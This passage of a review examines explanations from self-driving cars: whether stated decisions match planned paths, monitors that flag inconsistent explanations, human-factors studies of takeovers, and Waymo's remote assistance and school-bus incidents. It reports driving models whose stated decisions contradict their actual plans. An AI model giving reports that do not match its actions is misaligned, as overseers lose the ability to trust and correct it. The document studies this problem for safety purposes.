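MindDrive, another published model, does much worse, with a stated decision that contradicted its planned path 83.5% of the time. In one simulated scenario with a pedestrian, the stated decision was to hold a slow or moderate speed, but the planned path was to accelerate, and the car hit the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues also compared both outputs with an expert's driving. When the two outputs conflicted, the stated decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Someone overseeing MindDrive would therefore do better to watch the planned path than to read the stated decision.

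### Making the stated decision a commitment

Zhang and colleagues' own model, Commit2Drive, has to state a decision that software can measure. It chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as "stop within 16 m". Software can use a fixed rule to work out the same kind of decision from any path. If the path ends at a speed below 0.5 m/s, the decision is to stop. Otherwise, a speed change of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing down or accelerating, and a smaller change counts as keeping speed.

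They then closed the loophole in training. For each scene, software keeps the expert's route but changes the speed along it to produce a version for each of the other decisions where possible. It discards versions that collide with something or break certain traffic rules. The planner has to learn every remaining version, so the same scene now has several correct versions, and only the stated decision determines which one is required. The planner receives this decision through a lookup table that uses only the decision, its target and the current speed.

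When Zhang and colleagues forced a decision on Commit2Drive, the planned path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. On the same ten routes, the stated decision contradicted the planned path in 1.8% of moments for Commit2Drive and 80.1% for MindDrive. When the alternative paths were left out of training, the planned path followed every forced decision in only about a third of scenes. Commit2Drive also drove slightly better, scoring 78.5 on Bench2Drive, against 78.0 in MindDrive's published results and 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues ran MindDrive on their own equipment.

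Even so, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from what the car then did in 52.4% of moments. The model produces a new decision at every step, so it can output a decision to stop and replace that decision before the car has stopped. Its commitment applies to one plan, whereas an intention in Rao and Georgeff's sense persists until a condition ends it. A safety driver who reads "stop within 16 m" learns the current plan but cannot count on the car to stop. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

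The test also does not check why the model made a decision. The path may match the written decision to stop even if the model chose to stop for the wrong reason. To give the model better grounds for its decisions, Zhang and colleagues supply it with short factual sentences generated from the car's detectors. They had found that in ORION, another driving model, the language part's written beliefs about hazards contradicted the detectors in 12.9% of the moments they could score, and the language part was wrong in 84% of these disagreements.

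The lookup table works no matter where the decision comes from. In one experiment, two hand-written rules, for red lights and imminent collisions, made the decision instead of the language model whenever they applied. The planner carried out 7,372 of the rules' 7,375 decisions, although the driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6. A BDI agent could probably supply decisions in the same way, and its plans and beliefs would then explain each one.

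### When words outweigh the scene

If words do influence the path, false words can make the car drive badly. Winter and colleagues edited GridDriver's explanations on recorded scenes from nuScenes and measured how the length of its three-second path changed. These figures are for the version that receives the car's own motion as a separate input:

| Inserted text | Actual situation | Change in path length |
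|---|---|---|
| Warning about a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | −0.46 m |
| Warning about a pedestrian | No pedestrian | −0.49 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road free | +0.64 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road blocked | +0.55 m |

Because only the text changed, these effects are causal. The planner shortened the path by about the same amount whether or not there was a pedestrian, so it does not seem to have checked the warning against the scene. But the effects are small. A car at 10 m/s covers 30 m in three seconds, and braking steadily to a stop in that time would shorten the path by 15 m. Some of the influence may also have little to do with what the text means. Generic text lengthened the paths of stationary cars by 0.96 m, and Winter and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate explanations with starting to move.

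GridDriver also ran in a research vehicle, where it planned paths but did not steer. In that test, it wrote each explanation after planning the path, so the explanation could not have influenced that path.

Correcting a model's reasoning can also coincide with better driving. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), a monitor called TRUST detects doubtful reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 and steers the model towards better reasoning. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and made the car's paths more accurate in simulation. However, if the steering also changes the internal numbers behind the text, it could improve the paths without the words having much effect.

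### Changed explanations as a warning sign

An explanation can help an overseer detect trouble even if it does not control the car. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran the earlier Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of corruption: darkness, glare, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of noise. They checked whether the explanation changed by even one word and measured how far the path moved from the one planned on clean images.

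In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention. The average path deviation was 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. Each figure combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path rather than measuring a single distance on the road, so 21.8 m corresponds to a typical gap of 21.8/√64 = 2.7 m, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m.

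Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path deviation. They calculated it from only eight points, one for each kind of corruption, by comparing the share of explanations that changed with the average deviation. Each point averages nearly 2,000 scenarios, which removes most of the differences between scenarios, and severe corruption increases both quantities. Across the 15,968 individual comparisons, the correlation is 0.53, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the path moved (0.53²).

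A path can change without becoming less accurate. The average error, measured against the route the car actually took, rose from 2.00 m on clean images to between 2.01 m and 2.30 m on corrupted ones. In darkness, 39% of the explanations changed, but the error grew by only 0.05 m.

A foggy image can disturb both the words and the path, so the correlation between them does not show that the words caused the path to move. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the two outputs may depend on the same earlier processing. They also ran the model without written reasoning, and its average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. This suggests that writing helps, but they suppressed the text by limiting the output to one token, which also removed processing steps. The experiment therefore cannot show that the meaning of the words mattered.

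If explanations and paths tend to go wrong together, a monitor can treat a change in the explanation as a reason to check the path, even if one doesn't cause the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated every changed explanation as an alarm for a deviation of more than 5 m by their measure, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 m. The alarms were correct 83% of the time and caught 65% of the large deviations. This doesn't show that correcting the explanation would correct the path, or that the stated reason was the real one.

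The alarm also needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead. The wording of a single explanation does not reveal a corrupted image, because the model's statements that the lane is clear are worded just as confidently when the image is corrupted.

A monitor can also check whether the text and the path agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests such monitors on 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. Obvious contradictions are easy to catch, so a good test also needs subtle ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a language model to insert a single inconsistency into a driving record, worded so that a keyword search would miss it. Even a perfect monitor of agreement would miss an error that the text and the path share, such as treating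 a blocked lane as clear.

### The time it takes to write

Every word delays a planner that writes before it plans. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, measured the delay for their language-based planner, LAD:

| Text before the path | Time per plan | Distance travelled at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 ms | 0.4 m |
| Up to 10 tokens | 102 ms | 1.0 m |
| Up to 40 tokens | 222 ms | 2.2 m |

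When LAD writes ten tokens of text, it can update its plan about ten times a second. Ten tokens may be fewer than ten words, but they are enough for "stopping for a pedestrian at the crossing". The software can also cut the text short and request a path at any moment. This is a sensible safety feature, but the explanation may be missing in an emergency, when a safety driver would find it most useful.

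Ghosh and colleagues tested LAD in simulation. Its inputs are a map and a list of road users, so a real car would need extra time to process its camera images. Larger models are far slower. In the stress test, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scenario on a data-centre processor.

GridDriver avoids the wait by planning first and writing the sentence during later planning cycles. On a desktop graphics card, the path takes 33 ms and the full sentence takes 153 ms on average. In the research vehicle, GridDriver made 9.4 plans a second, and each sentence stayed on the screen for at least two seconds to reduce flicker. GridDriver made about 19 new plans in that time, so the sentence could easily describe a plan the car had already dropped.

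### Free text or a fixed list of states

The main advantage of free text is that it can describe situations outside a fixed list of states. None of the six states in the crossing example covers a mattress in the road or a police officer waving the car through, but a language model can describe both. Its descriptions can still be wrong. When GridDriver slowed near a dead end caused by construction, its explanation gave a moving vehicle as the reason, although the cars nearby were parked. A reviewer who compared a sample of its explanations with the camera images judged 80% of them fully correct.

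A fixed list of decisions is much easier to check than free text. A tester can force each of Commit2Drive's four decisions in turn and count how often the path follows it. To run the same test on SimLingo, Zhang and colleagues first had to sort 160 action phrases into those four decisions. Comparing free text automatically is also unreliable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that a standard similarity measure scored "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" above 0.85 out of 1, though the first implies a vehicle ahead and the second an empty road.

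Alongside its sentences, GridDriver can show 18 icons for things such as following or yielding, which it computes from the same internal numbers as the path. As with the parallel version of CW-Net, this doesn't prove that an icon names the cause of the path, but each icon has a fixed meaning that a tester can score. Winter and colleagues found that frequent sentences and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger on the road.

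A safety driver with a second or two to react needs a state from the fixed list. A remote assistant usually has time to read a sentence, and is most likely to be needed when nothing on the list fits the situation. An investigator should have both, with a record of whether the software wrote the sentence before or after it planned the path.

The car could also combine the two by reporting its intention as a fixed decision that tests have shown to control the path, and using free text only to describe what it has detected: "Stopping within 16 m. Possible mattress in the lane." The word "possible" should be based on a measured error rate, because the language model's tone doesn't show how reliable it is. The camera image should accompany the text, because if the model describes a fallen cyclist as a mattress, a remote assistant who can't see the image might tell the car to drive around and continue.

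## Experiments on which explanations people understand, trust and act on

Even a faithful report such as "Stopping within 16 m" is useful only if somebody understands it and acts on it. In most experiments on this, people rate explanations of short videos. Fewer experiments use a driving simulator, and very few take place on roads.

### Which explanations people rate highly

The largest collection of such ratings is HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025). To build it, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues showed 54 people animated driving scenes lasting 5 to 15 seconds. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. Each person watched seven of the 14 scenes and answered four prompts about each. The examples below are invented.

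| Type of explanation | What the prompt asked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The car's actions | "It turned right and stopped." |
| Teleological | Why it took these actions over others to reach its goal | "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross." |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced it | "It stopped because there were pedestrians at the crossing." |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would make it act differently | "With no pedestrians, it would have driven on." |

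Another 382 people each watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it, excluding the descriptive ones, on five-point scales. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for detail, satisfaction and completeness into a quality score. In their statistical model, answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt, by 0.09 and 0.10. These differences are almost equal, so they are not evidence that people prefer purposes to causes. A second analysis does provide such evidence, because raters' judgments of how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions predicted the quality score better than anything else they judged.

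Of the 986 explanations, 719 mixed at least two types. People seem to explain a car's behaviour by saying both what it responded to and what it was trying to do, much as an explainable state combines a belief with an intention.

The counterfactual prompt was at a disadvantage because it asked for changes to the scene rather than the reason for the action. A counterfactual can also convey the purpose of an action, as in "If it had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier studies of simple algorithms in which counterfactual explanations satisfied people more than mechanistic ones and helped them predict the algorithm's decisions.

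Half of the writers were told that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much purpose the raters found in them. The result supports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people explain machines in the terms they use for each other. However, all 382 raters read in the questionnaire that the car was self-driving, so the study cannot show whether people would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person was driving.

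These ratings measure how plausible an explanation is, not whether it matches the car's actual reasoning or helps anyone. Raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to one writer's statement that the car had acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe, although the writer had only inferred these motives from an animation. The raters did not have to use the explanations, for example to predict the car's next move or decide whether to brake.

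### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of explanations often report that they "work", but this can refer to at least four different things:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Ratings of anxiety or perceived safety | A passenger can be calm in a car that is about to hit someone |
| Stated trust | Questionnaires | Trust can rise although the car drives no better |
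| Accurate prediction | People's forecasts, compared with what the car does | A driver may foresee a crash too late to prevent it |
| Correct intervention | Takeovers when the car needs help, and none when it does not | It requires tests of both kinds of situation |

In an example from *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The reply may reflect confidence in the car, a wish to cooperate or a real ability to take over. An observer can easily mistake one of these for another, but each calls for a different response from the car.

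Researchers have studied accurate prediction less than comfort and trust. The CW-Net studies measured it, and *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that well-designed explanations helped drivers accurately assess the car's behaviour in unexpected situations. Correct intervention is the hardest of the four to study because researchers have to let the car fail.

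### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

An early experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), found that the messages drivers are most comfortable with can differ from those that help them drive most safely. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard no message.

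Students who heard only the action drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best of the four groups, averaging 1.06 times, but felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Students most liked hearing only the reason, but it did not make them drive any better than students who heard nothing.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message overloaded people, and that "Car is braking" made drivers passive because it implied that the car was in charge. The experiment measured neither effect directly, and overload is an odd explanation because the group that got the longer message drove best. Perhaps that message made the hazards more alarming, so drivers felt worse and steered more carefully.

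The evidence on safety is also weak. Of six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, only road-edge excursions differed significantly. Even if the messages had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six independent measures would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The students also steered the whole time and never had to correct a mistake by the car, so the result concerns how people drive alongside an automatic brake.

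### Explanations that are vague or wrong

In the study by Omeiza and colleagues described earlier, 39 people took three simulated drives, and only frequent errors made them more anxious. The same participants also reported how safe they felt and how much they wanted to take over, and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Measure | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 in 22 wrong | Specific, 12 in 24 wrong |
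|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per drive | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with mostly correct ones. Their wish to take over rose as soon as the explanations became specific, although only the difference between the first and last columns is statistically significant. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), also based on 39 people, found that specific explanations led more of them to think about taking over at certain points.

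One participant wanted to take over when the car described a pedestrian as a cyclist, but still felt safe in it. The car drove correctly throughout, so any takeover would have been a mistake. That impulse is therefore not useful in a passenger, though the same alertness might be useful in a safety driver. Participants could not take control, so the study does not show how many would have.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on 232 people using videos of a simulated car that always drove well. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the first version gave the correct reason, the second gave the wrong reason ("a cyclist is crossing the road"), and the third also gave the wrong action ("merging right").

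| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The result in the last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. But the viewers' reaction may have been reasonable, since they had no way of knowing whether the explanations were faithful to the car's beliefs. If a faithful explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, the car has a false belief that might cause bad driving at the next crossing, but the same mistake is little evidence about the driving if a separate program writes the explanations.

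Their confidence was also about 0.45 points lower when the wrong explanation described an action that would have caused a crash than when it described one that would not have. They watched each scene three times, which probably made the wording more noticeable than it would be on an ordinary journey, so the effects may not be the same size there.

Even with correct explanations, people preferred to take control from a car that was driving well in almost two thirds of responses. They stated these preferences after watching a video, and they may enjoy driving or want to be in charge. Still, if they acted on these preferences, better explanations would reduce needless takeovers but not come close to eliminating them.

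### Taking over when the car has missed something

The experiments most relevant to a safety driver test what happens when the car fails without detecting the failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such silent failures with 48 drivers, who supervised a car as it drove itself around a town in a moving simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, and no alarm sounded. Three were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

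The drivers had one of four displays, projected onto their view of the road:

- **Perception:** labelled boxes around the objects that the car had detected.
- **Plan:** a green line showing the path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping.
- **Both:** the boxes and the line together.
- **None:** no added information.

In the BDI model, the boxes show the car's beliefs and the line shows roughly what it intends. During a failure, the displays reflected the car's mistake, so the pedestrian had no box, or the line ran through her. The driver had to notice the missing box or the impossible path.

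After each event, the drivers filled in questionnaires about their trust and their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening on the road, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Compared with no display, the perception display raised awareness by 0.61 points (average 5.2, maximum 7). The plan display raised trust by 15.5 points, and both displays together raised it by 20.8 (average 45.7). But drivers with both displays reported 0.45 points less awareness than those with the perception display alone.

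Wang and colleagues counted a takeover when the driver pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel or turned the wheel more than 10 degrees. Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of the 218 events in the published tally. (Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288, so the tally does not include them all.) To find out how the displays affected this, the researchers used a model that splits each effect into two parts. One part operates through awareness, and the other covers everything else:

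| Display, compared with none | Effect on success through awareness | Remaining effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Plan | +0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

The figures are in the model's own units. All three effects through awareness are statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improve takeovers by improving awareness. A more cautious reading seems warranted, because the plan display's effects sum to no overall difference, and the remaining effects are so uncertain that the perception display's true total could also be close to zero.

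The questionnaires are another reason for doubt, because drivers rated their awareness after they had either avoided the hazard or failed to. A driver who has just hit a pedestrian is likely to report low awareness, whatever they noticed beforehand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The study also had only 12 drivers per display, which gave it less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

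The surroundings mattered much more than the display. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 m in 1.1 seconds. Awareness was also lower at night in the results tables, but the paper's discussion section has this the other way round.

Real drivers would probably do worse. The participants had practised on one silent failure and then met a new one roughly every five minutes, so they had reason to stay alert. A safety driver might supervise for months without seeing one. The simulation also stopped as soon as the driver took over, so the experiment did not test whether drivers could then steer to safety.

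### Takeover time and needless takeovers

Researchers usually measure how long a driver takes to respond to a car's request for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that studies' average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 m in that time. Takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, according to the review.

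Drivers who take over quickly don't always respond well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that warned drivers 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead of roadworks. It also cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. By that estimate, a driver with 10 seconds' warning takes 1.2 to 1.8 seconds longer to take over than one with 4 seconds, but still has over 4 seconds more to deal with the roadworks. An explanation that slightly delayed the takeover could also be worthwhile if the driver then steered into the open lane.

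*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also argues that, in takeover research generally, time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also affect its quality. Better measures include how hard the driver brakes and steers, and how much room remains between the car and the obstacle. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combines reaction times with subjective and objective ratings of quality, and tests how much these measures depend on drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity. Experiments on explanations would benefit from the same measures.

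They would also need to count needless takeovers. Wang and colleagues classified a takeover outside the danger period as an error and let the drive continue. Their analysis covered only whether and when drivers responded to the real hazards, so a display that made people brake at every crossing would do very well on both measures.

Needless takeovers matter because failures are rare. Suppose a car passes 1,000 crossings and misses a pedestrian at two of them. With a new display, the driver catches 95% of these failures instead of 80%, but also brakes needlessly at 1% of the other crossings. On average, the display prevents 0.3 collisions and causes about 10 needless stops, or 33 stops for each collision prevented. Most people would accept that if few of the stops caused a rear-end crash. If the car failed at only one crossing in a million, the same display would cause more than 60,000 needless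 stops for each collision prevented, and drivers would have learned to ignore it long before it prevented a collision.

### Do explanations cause overreliance?

An explanation might make people trust a car more than they should and watch it less. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that high trust in automation can reduce a driver's attention and awareness. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts often failed to notice that an AI system's explanations were wrong and believed the system.

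The silent-failure experiment provides the most worrying evidence. Drivers who could see the car's plan trusted it more, even though they gave their ratings after events in which that plan led towards a collision. Some may have been rating the display, which had helped to reveal the problem. But a manufacturer that measured only trust would conclude that the display was a success, although the model's estimates show no overall gain in takeovers.

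Some evidence also goes against this worry. The same experiment did not find that higher trust led to fewer successful takeovers, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. Viewers in Kaufman's study lost confidence as soon as the explanations were wrong. Explanations also do not reliably increase trust, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019).

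An explanation's effect probably depends a lot on whether it reveals the car's mistake. Viewers of Kaufman's videos could easily see that the car was right and the explanation was wrong, while in the silent failures the display showed the car's error. Neither experiment tested a car that is wrong but gives a reassuring explanation, such as "Yielding to the pedestrian" when the planner is about to drive on. Overreliance would be most dangerous in this case, which could occur in a car whose language model writes fluent text that does not control the path. Researchers could test it in the same simulator by adding a confident false sentence to some of the failures.

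### Do explanations overload people?

Two results are the main evidence for overload. Students who heard both the action and the reason were in a bad mood, and drivers who saw both the boxes and the path had lower awareness. Kaufman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI coach taught people to drive. In that experiment, telling learners both what to do and why was valuable, but too much of this information could overwhelm them.

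Yet the students with the longest message kept to the road best, and the silent-failure study did not measure workload. The boxes and the line may have competed for the same part of the driver's view, so layout may have been as much of a problem as quantity. Extra information can reduce workload if people can take it in without reading. Omeiza and colleagues describe a study by Kunze and others in which drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty at the edge of their vision had a lower workload and took over better.

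### When to explain

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, studied explanations on real roads, with an experimenter standing in for the automation. According to Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, people in the car wanted explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than continuously. A windscreen display that marked the different kinds of object on the road also increased their trust. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, had people judge how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving clips and likewise found that they wanted one mostly in emergencies and near-crashes.

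These findings suit passengers, who can ignore the display while nothing happens. They are a poor guide for safety drivers because a car designed around them, like the kitchen-robot algorithm, would say nothing when it has missed a pedestrian. A safety driver needs a constant display of what the car has detected, simple enough to check at a glance.

For passengers, a partial solution may be to let their own reactions trigger the explanation. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that passengers' body movements and physiological signals were especially useful for predicting when they wanted an explanation. Such triggers could work even when the car has detected nothing unusual.

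Atakishiyev and colleagues also report that drivers in a study by Haspiel and others preferred to hear an explanation before the car acted. The car can explain itself in time only if it forms its belief early enough. At 10 m/s, the car in the crossing example has to start braking 20 m from the line, so it would have to start a two-second sentence at 40 m to finish before then. If somebody steps out when the car is 25 m away, it can say only a word or two before it brakes, and the rest has to come afterwards.

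### How to word the states and how many to show

One way to word a car's explanations is to model them on how human experts describe their driving. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded an advanced driving instructor thinking aloud as he drove in London. In three hours of video, with 87 stops and 60 lane changes, he usually said what he had observed and then what he planned to do. When he mentioned another road user, he gave its type, what it was doing and where it was.

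For a safety driver, "Pedestrian at the crossing: stopping" is therefore probably better than "Stopping for a pedestrian at the crossing", because it starts with the belief, which the driver can check against the road. If the driver has time for only one word, "pedestrian" is more useful than "stopping", because the driver will feel the car stop anyway. A passenger may prefer a message that gives the purpose, such as "Stopping to let someone cross". "Someone" is still correct if the car has confused a pedestrian with a cyclist, so the passenger isn't worried by an error that doesn't affect the stop. The safety driver should still see the specific label.

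*When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites evidence that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's capability more accurately. That evidence supports using the value "possible" from the crossing example, as in "Possible pedestrian: slowing."

None of these experiments varied the number of states in a car's vocabulary, so they cannot show whether six is better than four or twenty. They do give some guidance on how much to show at once. A single sentence can combine one belief with one intention, as the message in Koo's experiment did, although some people will probably find it irritating. On a visual display, the beliefs should come first, and the planned path could appear only when it helps the driver decide something, for example when it passes close to a detected person. This would not help when the car has failed to detect someone, because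 the software could not recognise the conflict. A designer would have to test whether hiding the path most of the time improves the driver's awareness enough to outweigh that drawback.

How specific the states can be depends on how often they are right. Comparing Omeiza's two drives with specific explanations suggests that passengers tolerate one wrong explanation in 22 but not one in two. The limit could be anywhere between those rates, and it is probably lower for mistakes that would be dangerous if the car acted on them.

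## Remote assistants, investigators and the rules on oversight

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to check what it has detected. When its software cannot resolve an ambiguity, it contacts an operations centre. Someone there who was not already watching the car answers, usually within seconds.

### What the car asks and what the assistant sees

*Fleet response* (2024), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes the exchange between a car and a remote assistant as mainly questions and answers. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car may ask which lane they close. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. They can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Meanwhile the car keeps working on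 the problem, and usually solves it before anyone replies.

Other companies described similar systems in early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them. Motional replied that its car stops safely, then sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026), the assistant can also start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a safe stop.

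In BDI terms, a person answering Waymo's question about the cones settles a belief, and a person reviewing Motional's plan is asked to confirm an intention. A Waymo assistant who proposes a path supplies the intention. Zoox's display probably comes closest to an explainable state. According to Zoox's reply, its assistants can see what the car has detected and what it intends to do.

### What the car may refuse

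All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to follow it. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Tesla is a partial exception, because its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph when everything else has failed.

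The car can refuse advice much more easily when the advice is a path, because it can compare the path with its own sensor data and wait if something is in the way. An answer about a belief is harder to check, since the car may have asked because its own data was inconclusive. The companies' assurance is therefore weakest when the car most needs a person's help. For example, if the software cannot tell whether a bus's lights are flashing, it has little basis for rejecting a person's answer that they are not.

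An assistant also cannot correct a mistake the car has not detected. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and the assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. In a silent failure like those in the simulator experiments, the car does not send the assistant a question, and there is no driver in the seat to notice the failure.

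None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Some situations need a person at the scene. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports.

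### A wrong answer about a school bus

In one incident, also in Austin, a remote assistant's answer seems to have mattered a great deal. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so other drivers had to stop.

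An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car drove past, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

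The order of events suggests that the answer released the car from its stop, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey's staff ask whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main problem. The licensing concern is about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, which should matter little when the bus is standing still with its stop arms out. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. The preliminary report does not describe what was on the screen.

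The question was also badly designed. It combined two beliefs, that the vehicle was a school bus and that its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false, or even that the assistant couldn't see any signals. "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?", with "cannot tell" as a possible answer, would have been clearer.

The car could also treat the two answers differently, since a wrong "yes" causes a short wait and a wrong "no" could kill a child. Suppose cars ask about 1,000 active buses a month, and assistants wrongly answer "no" for one in 100. Ten cars a month would then drive on. If the software needed a second person to confirm every "no", and the two people's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about one bus in 10,000, or one every ten months. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both people would be looking at the same video.

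### The same behaviour from a different cause

Waymo cars had already passed stopped school buses in 2025 because of a software change unrelated to remote assistants. Waymo describes the change in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars' software includes a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. In some cars that were yielding to a school bus, the software then classified the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

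This is an unusually clear case of a false belief leading to a bad intention. The car could have detected the bus and its lights correctly, but it also believed that it was in somebody's way, and it prioritized moving over waiting. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for the bus would take priority.

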